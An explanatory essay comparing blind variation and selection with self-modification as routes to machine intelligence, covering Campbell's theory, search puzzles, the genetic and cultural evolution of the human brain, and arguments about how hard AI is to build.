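# Blind variation and selection as a route to general machine intelligence, compared with self-modification

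## What is blind variation and selection, and how does it differ from self-modification?

Blind variation and selection produces well-adapted things without a designer. Something generates changes without information about which will help. The variants that do better on a test survive and become the starting point for the next round. In natural selection, the best-known case, copying errors alter genes, and the organisms with more useful alterations leave more offspring. This process produced the human brain and, with it, general intelligence, the ability to learn and to solve nearly any kind of problem. Computer scientists have imitated the process for decades in evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones.

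A self-modifying system changes its own code or design. The change is deliberate when the system chooses it because it predicts, or can prove, that it is an improvement. If each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good relied on this feedback loop in 1965 when he argued that a capable enough machine would design still better machines.

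Blind variation and selection might lead to a machine with general intelligence, and so might self-modification. The two are not quite opposites, but the word "blind" makes it easy to see the first as filtered luck and the second as foresight.

### Campbell's thesis

The phrase comes from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996), who published an article on "blind variation and selective retention" in creative thought in 1960. Social scientists know him mostly for his research methods, but the National Academy of Sciences' *Donald T. Campbell* ranks this concept as his most important contribution.

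He had forerunners, eight of whom Cziko collects in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*. The economist W. Stanley Jevons thought that a great mind probably makes more errors than a lesser one because it makes many more guesses. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described ideas colliding on a sleepless night. He supposed that the mind combines ideas blindly and unconsciously, and that only the few harmonious combinations reach awareness.

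Campbell turned such remarks into a general claim. He wrote that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", and he extended this to every increase in the fit between a system and its surroundings, including genetic adaptation, perception, learning and science. He reasoned that existing knowledge cannot guide a learner beyond what is already known, so learning something new requires trying things without knowing which will work.

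Selection achieves little if it can only choose among existing variants. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of the same book, compares this to standing at a locked door with ten keys and having no other option if none fits. A process that makes new variants is more powerful, and cumulative selection is more powerful still, because it repeatedly keeps the best variants so far and varies them. Retained knowledge can also do some of the selecting. For example, a chess player can reject a bad move in her head before an opponent punishes it on the board. Campbell called knowledge that selects in place of the outside world a "vicarious selector", which the Principia Cybernetica Web lists as one of the three basic ideas of his framework.

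### What "blind" means

Campbell required blind variations to be "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence" (quoted in Riegler, 2008, *Natural or Internal Selection?*). That is, a change must not be more likely to occur because it would be useful at that moment. Blind changes can still have causes, and some can be more likely than others.

Biologists use the same idea, and philosophers have made it exact. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, takes a definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a. Let u be the probability that A mutates into a, and v the probability that a mutates into A. Mutation is directed if two things hold:

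- u is greater than v, and
- u is greater than v *because* a has the higher fitness.

Biologists call a mutation blind, or undirected, when its usefulness plays no part in causing it. Blind mutations need not all be equally likely. Ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate at some places in a genome, and mutation in one direction can be more common than mutation in the reverse direction. The more common change will occasionally happen to be helpful, but it is still blind, because the light would have had the same effect had the change been fatal.

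Blind variation need not involve chance. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, points out that a deterministic process can be blind if nobody can predict its outcome without running it. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, also counts systematic search as blind. For example, someone who tries every key on a ring in order is following a rule but doesn't know which key will work.

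Campbell did not always use "blind" in this sense. Kronfeldner notes that one sentence of the 1960 article implies that correct trials must be no more likely than incorrect ones, which is a stricter condition than the biological one. In 1974 he set a much weaker condition, explaining "blind" as "unjustified", so that a guess is blind if the guesser does not know in advance that it is worthwhile. A doctor who picks the most likely of five diagnoses makes an unjustified guess, because she may be wrong. But her guess is not blind in the biological sense, because her training made the right answer more likely to occur to her.

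Kronfeldner puts these meanings of "blind" on a scale of coupling, the degree to which the factors that decide whether a variant survives also influence whether it appears. Biologists reserve "blind" for zero coupling. Campbell's later usage applies it to everything short of total coupling, where every proposal is right and selection is unnecessary. The biologists' meaning is better for comparing search with design, because Campbell's would count nearly every engineer who ever built a prototype as working blind.

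### Is human invention blind?

Whether Campbell's thesis is bold or bland depends on the same choice. If "blind" means unjustified, the thesis is hard to deny and says little, since of course people do not know beforehand whether a new idea will work. Simonton's recent defence runs close to this. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1: p, the probability that it comes to mind at once; u, its usefulness; and v, how much the thinker already knows about that usefulness. Creativity is then

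c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

and an idea is blind to the extent that v is near zero. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. It follows that the most creative ideas must be blind, but it follows because Simonton built surprise into the definition of creativity. He grants that the result looks like a tautology, and argues that the theory makes testable predictions all the same. The formula does have one real merit, which is that it treats blindness as a matter of degree.

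If "blind" means undirected, the thesis is bold, and it seems wrong as a description of how people invent things. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, argues that creative minds generate a few possibilities intelligently, with better than chance odds of success. Human memory stores related items so that one can call up another, and what comes to mind reflects both what the person knows and the problem at hand. She imagines the inventor of the beanbag chair, stuck on a design, going home and throwing beanbags to his baby. The next day, without first generating many random chair designs, he sees that if a small beanbag takes the shape of a hand, a big one could take the shape of a body.

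Gabora also doubts that ideas are judged by a stable standard. Picasso made 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica*, and each one changed his conception of the painting, which changed how he judged the next. In her view, sketches that were never judged by the same criteria do not compete in any Darwinian sense.

Her most important objection is that if the proposals are already biased towards what works, the improvement comes from that bias and not from selection, so a theory of selection no longer explains it. This is right up to a point, but it doesn't follow that selection explains nothing. Kronfeldner, herself a critic of Campbell's analogy, observes that only total coupling makes selection superfluous. With anything less, some proposals fail, and something has to weed them out.

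Campbell also replied that informed guesses are themselves the product of earlier blind trials. Heylighen gives the example of a person tackling a practical problem, whose expectations about what will work came from previous successes and failures. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where guesses come from*, accept that rules of thumb direct much human guessing. They compare these rules to preadaptations, which are existing structures that take on a new use as a complex organ evolves.

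This is plausible as history, though Heylighen calls it a postulate and supports it only with Ockham's razor, arguing that variation with foreknowledge would need extra explanation. Cziko concludes in *Universal Selection Theory* that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism that produces fit works by selection today, but is more defensible if he means that any such mechanism first arose through selection. That seems about right. But it doesn't much help anyone choose between two ways to build a machine, because although an engineer's knowledge may rest on a very long history of trial and error, that trial and error has already happened.

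### Three questions about any method of improvement

Riegler borrows an analogy about a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the class can read, but not how any of the children learned. Selection likewise does not explain where the variants came from, so it helps to ask separately who proposes a change, how the process accepts it and what the change alters.

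A proposed change may be random or come from an informed source, such as an engineer, a calculation or a language model. It may be accepted based on a test of the finished variant, or on a prediction or proof that the variant will be better. It may alter a product, such as a wing or a circuit, or the improver itself.

Gradient descent, which appears in the table below, is the standard way to train neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the network's error, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions.

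| Process | Who proposes the change | How the process accepts it | What the change alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Chance: mutation and recombination | Test: survival and reproduction | Organisms, occasionally including their machinery for copying genes |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Chance: a random number generator | Test: a score | Candidate solutions; the algorithm stays as it was |
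| Gradient descent | A calculation from the error | Prediction: the slope points downhill | The network's weights; the training rule stays as it was |
| Engineer | Knowledge and experience | Prediction, then usually a test | A product |
| Self-modifying program | Chance or something informed | Test, prediction or proof | The program itself |

Gradient descent does not fit neatly into either category. Like evolution, it proceeds in small steps without a design for the finished network. Yet its steps are not blind, because the error determines their direction, and the basic method does not try out rival steps and keep the best. Cziko classes it as "instruction" rather than selection. He also warns that it can leave a network stuck at a poor solution, which it can escape only by starting again from a new random state. That was a reasonable worry about the small networks of the time, but it looks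 weaker now that engineers train enormous networks this way.

As the last row shows, a system can use both blind variation and self-modification, because blindness describes how changes are proposed and self-modification describes what they alter. For example, a program could modify itself by blind variation if it mutated its own source code at random and kept whatever tested well. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, is at the opposite extreme from natural selection on all three questions. Many designs are possible between these extremes, including systems in which a language model proposes changes and a test selects among them.

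### A hidden string of 100 bits

We can quantify these differences with a small puzzle. Someone has written down a string of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A searcher submits strings and receives a score for each. The rule for scoring strings is the *fitness function*, and the program that computes the score is the *evaluator*. To begin with, let the score be the number of bits that match the original string.

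Suppose the searcher ignores partial scores and guesses whole strings at random. Each guess has one chance in 2^100 of being right, so success takes about 2^100 (1.3 × 10^30) tries on average. A computer that checked a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Now let the searcher start from one random string, with about 50 bits right, and flip a single bit chosen at random. If the score does not fall, the flip stays; otherwise the searcher undoes it. When k bits are still wrong, the chance of hitting one of them is k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k tests on average. Adding up the waits from 50 wrong bits down to one gives

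100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450 tests.

The sum in brackets is the 50th harmonic number, about 4.5. The early gains take two tests each and the final one takes 100. The last ten bits take about 293 of the 450 tests, because by then nearly every random flip makes a correct bit wrong.

The flips are as blind as the whole-string guesses, since the searcher is no more likely to pick a given bit if it is wrong. The drop from 10^30 to 450 comes entirely from a score that counts partial success and a rule that preserves it.

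Knowledge of the problem reduces the number of tests further. A searcher who knows that each bit affects the score independently can flip each one once, in order, which takes about 100 tests. A vaguer hint also helps: if each wrong bit is twice as likely as each right one to be flipped next, the average falls from 450 tests to 250. Fifty of those flips succeed and selection rejects the other 200, so the result depends on both the proposer and selection, though Gabora would credit the proposer.

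On this puzzle, knowledge speeds up the search by a factor of four or five, which is trivial compared with the speedup from the graded score. But the puzzle is about as easy as puzzles get. A *fitness landscape* is the map from every possible design to its score, pictured as terrain with peaks and valleys. Here the terrain is a single hill, and correcting any wrong bit raises the score. If the puzzle had 100 smoothly adjustable dials instead of bits, gradient descent could work out which way to turn all of them from one calculation.

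Knowledge of the problem saves more tests when the landscape is rougher. Suppose the bits are grouped into 50 pairs, and a pair scores 2 if both bits are right, 1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is right. A pair with both bits wrong is a trap, because flipping either bit lowers the score. The one-bit searcher ends up with about half the pairs trapped and a score near 75 out of 100. That string is a *local optimum*, a design that no small change improves although better designs exist elsewhere. Flipping two random bits at a time will fix the trapped pairs, but it takes roughly 19,000 more tests. Someone who knows how the bits pair up needs at most 150 tests from the start, since each pair has only three other settings to try. Knowledge reduced the number of tests by a factor of four or five on the smooth hill, and here it reduces it by a factor of more than a hundred.

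In the final case, every string except the perfect one scores zero. Cziko's example is a thief with a stolen bank card and 10,000 possible PINs, where a failed attempt gives the thief no clue about which PIN to try next. The one-bit searcher now moves at random, because no flip lowers the score, and again needs on the order of 2^100 tests. Testing bits one at a time hardly helps, and avoiding repeats only halves the average, to about 6 × 10^29 tests. An informed proposer can still help, but only if its information about the string comes from somewhere other than the score.

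## How did natural selection produce human intelligence?

Natural selection had no outside information to guide it, such as the hints that help solve an all-or-nothing puzzle. It favored animals only by how many descendants they left, so each change on the way to the human brain could spread only if it helped the animals that carried it at the time, or at least did them little harm. Fossils, genomes and neuron counts have made the sequence of changes fairly clear, but researchers still dispute why the changes happened in hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees.

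### From nerve nets to primate brains

Organisms responded to their surroundings long before any had a brain. A bacterium finds food by comparing the concentration of sugar now with that of a few seconds ago, and it turns less often when the concentration is rising. Larger bodies need faster signals than drifting chemicals can provide. Neurons are cells that meet this need by carrying electrical signals over a distance. They probably first appeared more than 550 million years ago. Jellyfish still have little more than a loose net of them. In animals that move head first, neurons gathered near the eyes and mouth, and these clusters became brains. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill.

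The evolutionary branch that led to humans ran through the early mammals, in which a layered sheet of neurons called the neocortex spread over the brain, and then through the primates. Other branches also produced clever animals, such as octopuses and crows.

Primate species with larger brains gain more neurons for the added mass than rodent species do. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compares species whose neurons her group had counted. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so neuron density falls in proportion to brain mass to the power −0.367, compared with −0.123 in primates. A brain ten times as heavy therefore has about 4.3 times as many neurons in a rodent and 7.5 times as many in a primate. A capybara and an owl monkey each have about 1.5 billion neurons, though the capybara's brain weighs nearly five times as much.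 The table gives Herculano-Houzel's figures for five species, with energy use estimated from the number of neurons.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 13 million | 0.4 kcal |
| Rat | 1.8 g | 200 million | 31 million | 1.2 kcal |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 38 kcal |
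| Baboon | 149 g | 11 billion | 2.9 billion | 66 kcal |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 516 kcal |

According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, so it is a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. An elephant's brain is larger and has about 251 billion neurons, by the count in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, but only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex. Chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons, roughly 8 billion of them in the cortex.

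In every species that Herculano-Houzel examined, the brain uses about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, whatever its size. A chimpanzee with as many neurons as a human would therefore need about 350 kcal more a day. The adult human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. In childhood, when connections between neurons are forming fastest, it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. Natural selection would have quickly eliminated larger brains that used this much energy unless they brought a steady benefit.

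### Three million years of growth

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, sequenced most chromosomes of six ape species from end to end and dated the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Generation Length* cites an older date of 7 to 8 million years ago, based on genetic parentage tests that put the average age of chimpanzee parents at 24.6 years. At 25 years per generation, these dates imply 220,000 to 320,000 generations. Studies that assume shorter generations get higher counts, such as 350,000 in *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes*. About 300,000 is close enough for most purposes.

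Hominin brains grew little for about half of that time. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brains of the earliest hominins at around 350 ml and those of *Australopithecus*, three million years ago, at about 450 ml. Modern humans and Neanderthals reached 1,350 to 1,500 ml. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 233 fossils from the last 3.2 million years, or about 127,600 generations. It found little change until 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, a second standstill until 0.7 million, and then growth until nearly the present.

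His analysis also shows how slow the growth was. Average brain volume rose by about 13 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread among individuals at one time), or 0.0001 of a standard deviation per generation. But the average typically shifted by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, up or down, from one generation to the next. If every shift had been upward, the whole increase would have taken about 90 generations. No real population could have sustained that, because it would have run out of genetic differences to select among, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of variation did not limit the speed of growth. For most of the three million years, selection either did not consistently favour larger brains or favoured them only slightly, because their disadvantages nearly cancelled their benefits.

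It is less certain whether brains grew in steps. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) accounted for body size and repeated their analysis on 1,000 versions of the family tree and the data. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later species than in earlier ones, and that the appearance of new species did not itself add to the growth. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* contains the opposite interpretation, that long periods without growth make the record too uneven to fit a steady process within species. Both interpretations depend on which fossils belong to which species, and that is often unclear.

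The trend also had exceptions. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* recounts that *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated stone tools with a brain of about 430 ml. Nor were very large brains limited to the ancestors of living people. A skull found at Harbin in China held a brain of about 1,420 ml, and proteins and DNA recovered from it in 2025 showed that it belonged to a Denisovan, a member of an extinct group related to Neanderthals.

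### What the genes do

Many of the best-studied genetic changes began as copying errors that duplicated part of a gene. The original gene still works, so the copy can change without killing the organism.

The gene ARHGAP11B arose in this way around five million years ago. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, a single DNA letter later changed from C to G, which gave the gene its present effect on progenitors, the dividing cells in the embryo that produce neurons. The first progenitors line the brain's fluid-filled cavities. They give rise to a second set, called basal progenitors, which can divide several more times before their descendants become neurons. Even one extra round of doubling would produce twice as many neurons, and a human's cortex has about twice as many as a chimpanzee's.

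Researchers have put the human-specific gene ARHGAP11B into several animals that lack it. In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found more basal progenitors, a longer period of neuron production and more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*). In marmoset fetuses, the gene enlarged the neocortex and made its normally smooth surface fold. The most direct evidence comes from organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding the gene to chimpanzee tissue doubled the number of basal progenitors, and that blocking it in human tissue reduced them to the chimpanzee level.

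The NOTCH2NL genes, partial copies of a gene called NOTCH2, delay the point at which progenitors turn into neurons. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that people who lack some of these copies tend to have small heads, and people with extra copies tend to have large ones. Yet one of the genes, NOTCH2NLB, probably could not have enlarged the cortex alone. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested it and a neighbouring gene, NBPF14, in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids (*A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*). NOTCH2NLB multiplied the first set of progenitors without producing more of the second. NBPF14 made the daughters of the first set detach and join the second, which by itself would have depleted the first set. Together, the two genes enlarged the second set while maintaining the first. However,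 *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* reports that after NOTCH2NL genes appeared, they evolved towards lower protein levels.

Other changes affected the switches that control genes. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of vertebrate evolution and then changed quickly in hominins. The first one described, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Chickens and chimpanzees differ at two of those letters, while chimpanzees and humans differ at 18. Another region, HARE5, controls a gene involved in brain growth. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, gave mice the human version, and the mice developed a larger neocortex with more neurons. Four human-specific letters accounted for the human version's stronger effect. Researchers have tested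 only a few of the thousands of such regions this thoroughly.

*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives a good reason not to overstate the role of the new genes. A macaque has 1.7 billion cortical neurons and a chimpanzee about 8 billion, a nearly fivefold difference that arose without any gene unique to humans. The later doubling in humans may have needed little more than adjustments to the same mechanisms. An increase in progenitor cells also doesn't establish an increase in intelligence, and most of these experiments counted cells without testing how well the animals think.

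### What did selection favour?

Ecological accounts hold that larger brains helped hominins find food, remember where it was and get at it. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species and found larger brains in fruit-eaters than in leaf-eaters, whereas group size predicted little. Better food would also have supplied the energy for extra neurons. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* presents a model in which getting more calories per hour of foraging is enough to support them, even without cooking. But having enough energy for a large brain does not explain why selection favored one, since hominins could have used the same calories to raise more children.

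According to the social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar popularised in the 1990s, the main pressure for intelligence came from dealing with other hominins. Allies and rivals change their behaviour in response to one's own, so every gain in cunning raises the standard for everyone else, which would explain why brains kept growing for so long. Dunbar supported the idea by showing that primates with a relatively large neocortex live in larger groups. Later work has weakened this evidence. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Link between Brain Size and Behavioural Ecology in Primates*, found little sign of the effect in two large datasets, and warned that even their ecological results differed between the two. Orangutans are also a problem for the hypothesis, because they live mostly alone but have nearly three times as many neurons as baboons, which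 live in troops.

On the cultural account, natural selection favored large brains because they made it easier to learn from others. Better learners preserve more useful knowledge, which makes being a good learner more valuable. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone. The cultural account predicts a difference in social learning, though the comparison is not quite fair because the demonstrators were human.

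The weakness of the cultural explanation is its timing. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 Million Years of Stone Tool Complexity Suggests That Cumulative Culture Began during the Middle Pleistocene*, counted the steps needed to make ancient tools. Until about 600,000 years ago, the tools were simple enough that individuals could have made them without drawing on a long tradition. Culture could therefore have driven the second period of growth that Gingerich identified, but probably not the first, unless the early traditions involved wood, plants or hides that have rotted.

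A mix of selection pressures looks more likely to explain human intelligence than any single one. *Inference of Ecological and Social Drivers of Human Brain-Size Evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) modelled how much energy a growing body should spend on its brain. Human-sized brains evolved in the model when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% involved cooperation and 10% involved competition between groups. These percentages are results of the model and depend on its assumptions. *Evolutionary–Developmental (Evo-Devo) Dynamics of Hominin Brain Size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a later version of the model and found that brains could triple in size without direct selection for brain size, because the developmental changes that enlarged brains also increased fertility. If this is right, the benefits of large brains may not explain why they grew.

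### Why much human ability is not in the genes

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside a creek in the Australian interior (Joseph Henrich, *The Secret of Our Success*, 2015). They had human brains and a strong incentive to use them. They were eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they did not know how to prepare it safely. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

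In cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. People with brains about as large as today's lived 300,000 years ago, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old. Nearly every healthy child can learn to read, although natural selection cannot have adapted the brain to reading in so short a time.

Culture can accumulate improvements even when nobody understands them. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, Derex and colleagues (2019) asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each person saw the previous person's last settings and speeds. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants understood the physics no better than earlier ones. This resembles Campbell's blind variation, though people usually have some idea of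 what might help. A useful change in behaviour can spread within days, much faster than a useful mutation, which needs many generations.

Comparisons between machines and the human species should distinguish two achievements. Genetic evolution produced a brain that can learn from others. Most of a modern engineer's impressive abilities came later, through a faster process that ran on many such brains at once.

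### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Identifying the target of a single synapse among the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would need about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

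The genome therefore cannot specify each synapse individually. But short rules, such as "connect to your neighbours" or "grow towards this chemical", can generate large patterns of connections, so experience need not set every synapse. In *A Critique of Pure Learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) points out that many animals do remarkable things soon after birth, and argues that such rules equip them with useful circuits. In his view, most animal behaviour owes more to inherited wiring than to learning.

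Humans rely more heavily on learning, but they too start with a structure that makes some things easy to learn. The gene SRGAP2C, another duplicate unique to humans, illustrates how selection can act on learning itself. It makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number. *A Human-Specific Modifier of Cortical Connectivity and Circuit Function* (Schmidt et al., 2021) reports that mice given the gene became better at learning to tell textures apart by touch, although the gene contains no information about textures. Natural selection was searching among recipes of at most 750 megabytes for building a learner, a much smaller space than the set of all possible adult brains.

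### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also change the course of the evolution that produces it. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that abilities animals learn can become partly innate over many generations, even though what parents learn is not written into the genes they pass on. This is now called the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presents a simple simulation of it, using a 20-bit version of the puzzle in which only the perfect string scores.

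An organism in the simulation has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Each connection has its own gene. Version 1 makes the connection, which is always correct, and version 0 leaves it out, which is always wrong. The third version, written "?", leaves the connection open, and the organism tries random settings for it during its life until it finds the useful arrangement or runs out of trials. Organisms that succeed early are more likely to become parents. The simulation has 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials in each lifetime, and in the starting population half the genes are open, a quarter are correct and a quarter are wrong (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*).

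Without open genes, the search is hopeless in practice. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible genomes, so a population of 1,000 would hit the right one about once in a thousand generations. Mating would then usually break it up again. With open genes, an organism that has no wrong gene stands some chance of learning the rest, and the chance rises with each correct gene:

| Genes left open, with all others correct | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
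|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

Learning turns a single spike in fitness into a hill. About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong gene, and there is a roughly 40% chance that at least one organism succeeds. A successful organism's descendants spread. According to Houghton, after about 20 generations the wrong versions have disappeared, and about 55% of the genes are correct and 45% open. Hinton and Nowlan's runs without learning never solved the problem.

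The saving is smaller than it first appears. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials, could involve 20 million trials, well over the number of possible networks. Learning helped without reducing the amount of testing, because a trial takes far fewer resources than a whole organism, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, and because learning gave credit for partial success.

They attribute the remaining open genes to weak selection, arguing that an organism quickly learns the last few connections. That cannot be the full explanation, because learning with nine open genes takes 512 trials on average, half a lifetime, so filling in one more should still help a good deal. Inman Harvey's *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (1993) adds chance as a cause. The descendants of a few early successes take over the population, and where those founders had an open gene, few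 correct versions are left for selection to favour.

Cooperation can also provide a slope for selection to climb. Houghton removed learning from the model and put the organisms in groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 out of 20, then slowly towards 20. Houghton fairly calls the model "simple to the point of caricature", but it describes a way for social life to help evolution find a complex ability, apart from the reasons social animals need one.

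Hinton and Nowlan also caution that the Baldwin effect matters only where the fitness landscape would be hard to climb without learning. Nobody knows how often that was the case as real brains evolved.

### Is natural variation blind?

The genes in Hinton and Nowlan's model vary blindly, even though the organisms learn. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück gave the classic evidence that real mutations are blind. They grew separate cultures of bacteria, each from a few cells, then spread each culture on a plate covered with a virus and counted the survivors.

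If contact with the virus caused resistance, every bacterium would have had the same small chance of becoming resistant, and similar cultures would have had similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arose by chance during growth, the numbers would vary widely, because earlier mutations leave more resistant descendants. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. The variance was about sixty times the mean. The two would have been roughly equal if contact had caused resistance, so the useful mutations had occurred before the bacteria met the virus.

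That settled the question for only one trait in one species. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported that starving bacteria seemed to produce the mutations they needed. Later experiments traced the effect largely to stress, which raises mutation rates generally, and to extra copies of the relevant gene.

*Mutation Bias Reflects Natural Selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Monroe, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) more recently challenged the idea that mutation is blind. It reported that in this small plant, mutations were half as frequent inside genes as outside them, and rarer still in essential genes. Liu and Zhang (2022) replied in *Is the Mutation Rate Lower in Genomic Regions of Stronger Selective Constraints?* that many of the supposed mutations were probably sequencing errors, which cluster in repetitive DNA and could create the same pattern. They found no such protection of genes in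 yeast or humans. Monroe's group has defended its conclusion. Even if that conclusion is right, mutation would still be blind in the biologists' sense, because a lower mutation rate in an essential gene prevents helpful changes along with harmful ones.

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, raise a more interesting objection. They accept that mutations to DNA are blind, but point out that a mutation affects the body only through development, which selection has shaped. For example, if longer left legs and longer right legs have repeatedly been useful together, selection favours networks of genes in which one mutation lengthens both. Later mutations are still blind, but they more often produce workable bodies. In the earlier puzzle with paired bits, this would be like a searcher coming to flip the right pairs instead of single bits. Watson and Szathmáry show that the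 mathematics matches a simple rule for training neural networks, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

Critics of such ideas are right that selection cannot prepare organisms for a future that has not happened, but ordinary learning has the same limit. Both learning and evolved development work well on new problems to the extent that those problems resemble old ones.

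A post on the blog Overcoming Bias suggests that brains are full of redundant tools, which evolution, learning and culture can recombine. The conjecture is based on a toy problem in which evolution has to connect logic gates into a working circuit. Four gates are enough for any of the required circuits, but blind changes find improvements much more easily with sixteen, because many different arrangements then do the same job. The post has no data to test the conjecture about brains, though the conjecture would fit the way people sometimes recover abilities after brain damage.

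A blind mutation of one DNA letter in the gene ARHGAP11B could increase the number of basal progenitors, which produce cortical neurons, without a matching mutation for every new neuron. This was possible because the rules of development must already have guided where young neurons went and how they connected. Biologists do not know how much of this flexibility selection favoured because it made later improvement easier, and how much is a by-product of how embryos grow.

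## Does our existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Mutation and selection produced the human brain without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, might expect to build something comparable. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1976 with an analogy to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things can fly long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought intelligent animals similarly show that thinking machines are possible. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more formal version in 2010. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, and before long.

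Neither version settles whether engineers would copy evolution's method or find another. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore separate two arguments. The *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is solvable by some method or other:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
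3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* has the same first two premises, but it claims that engineers could rerun the process itself:

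1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence.
4. So evolutionary algorithms will before long produce human-level intelligence.

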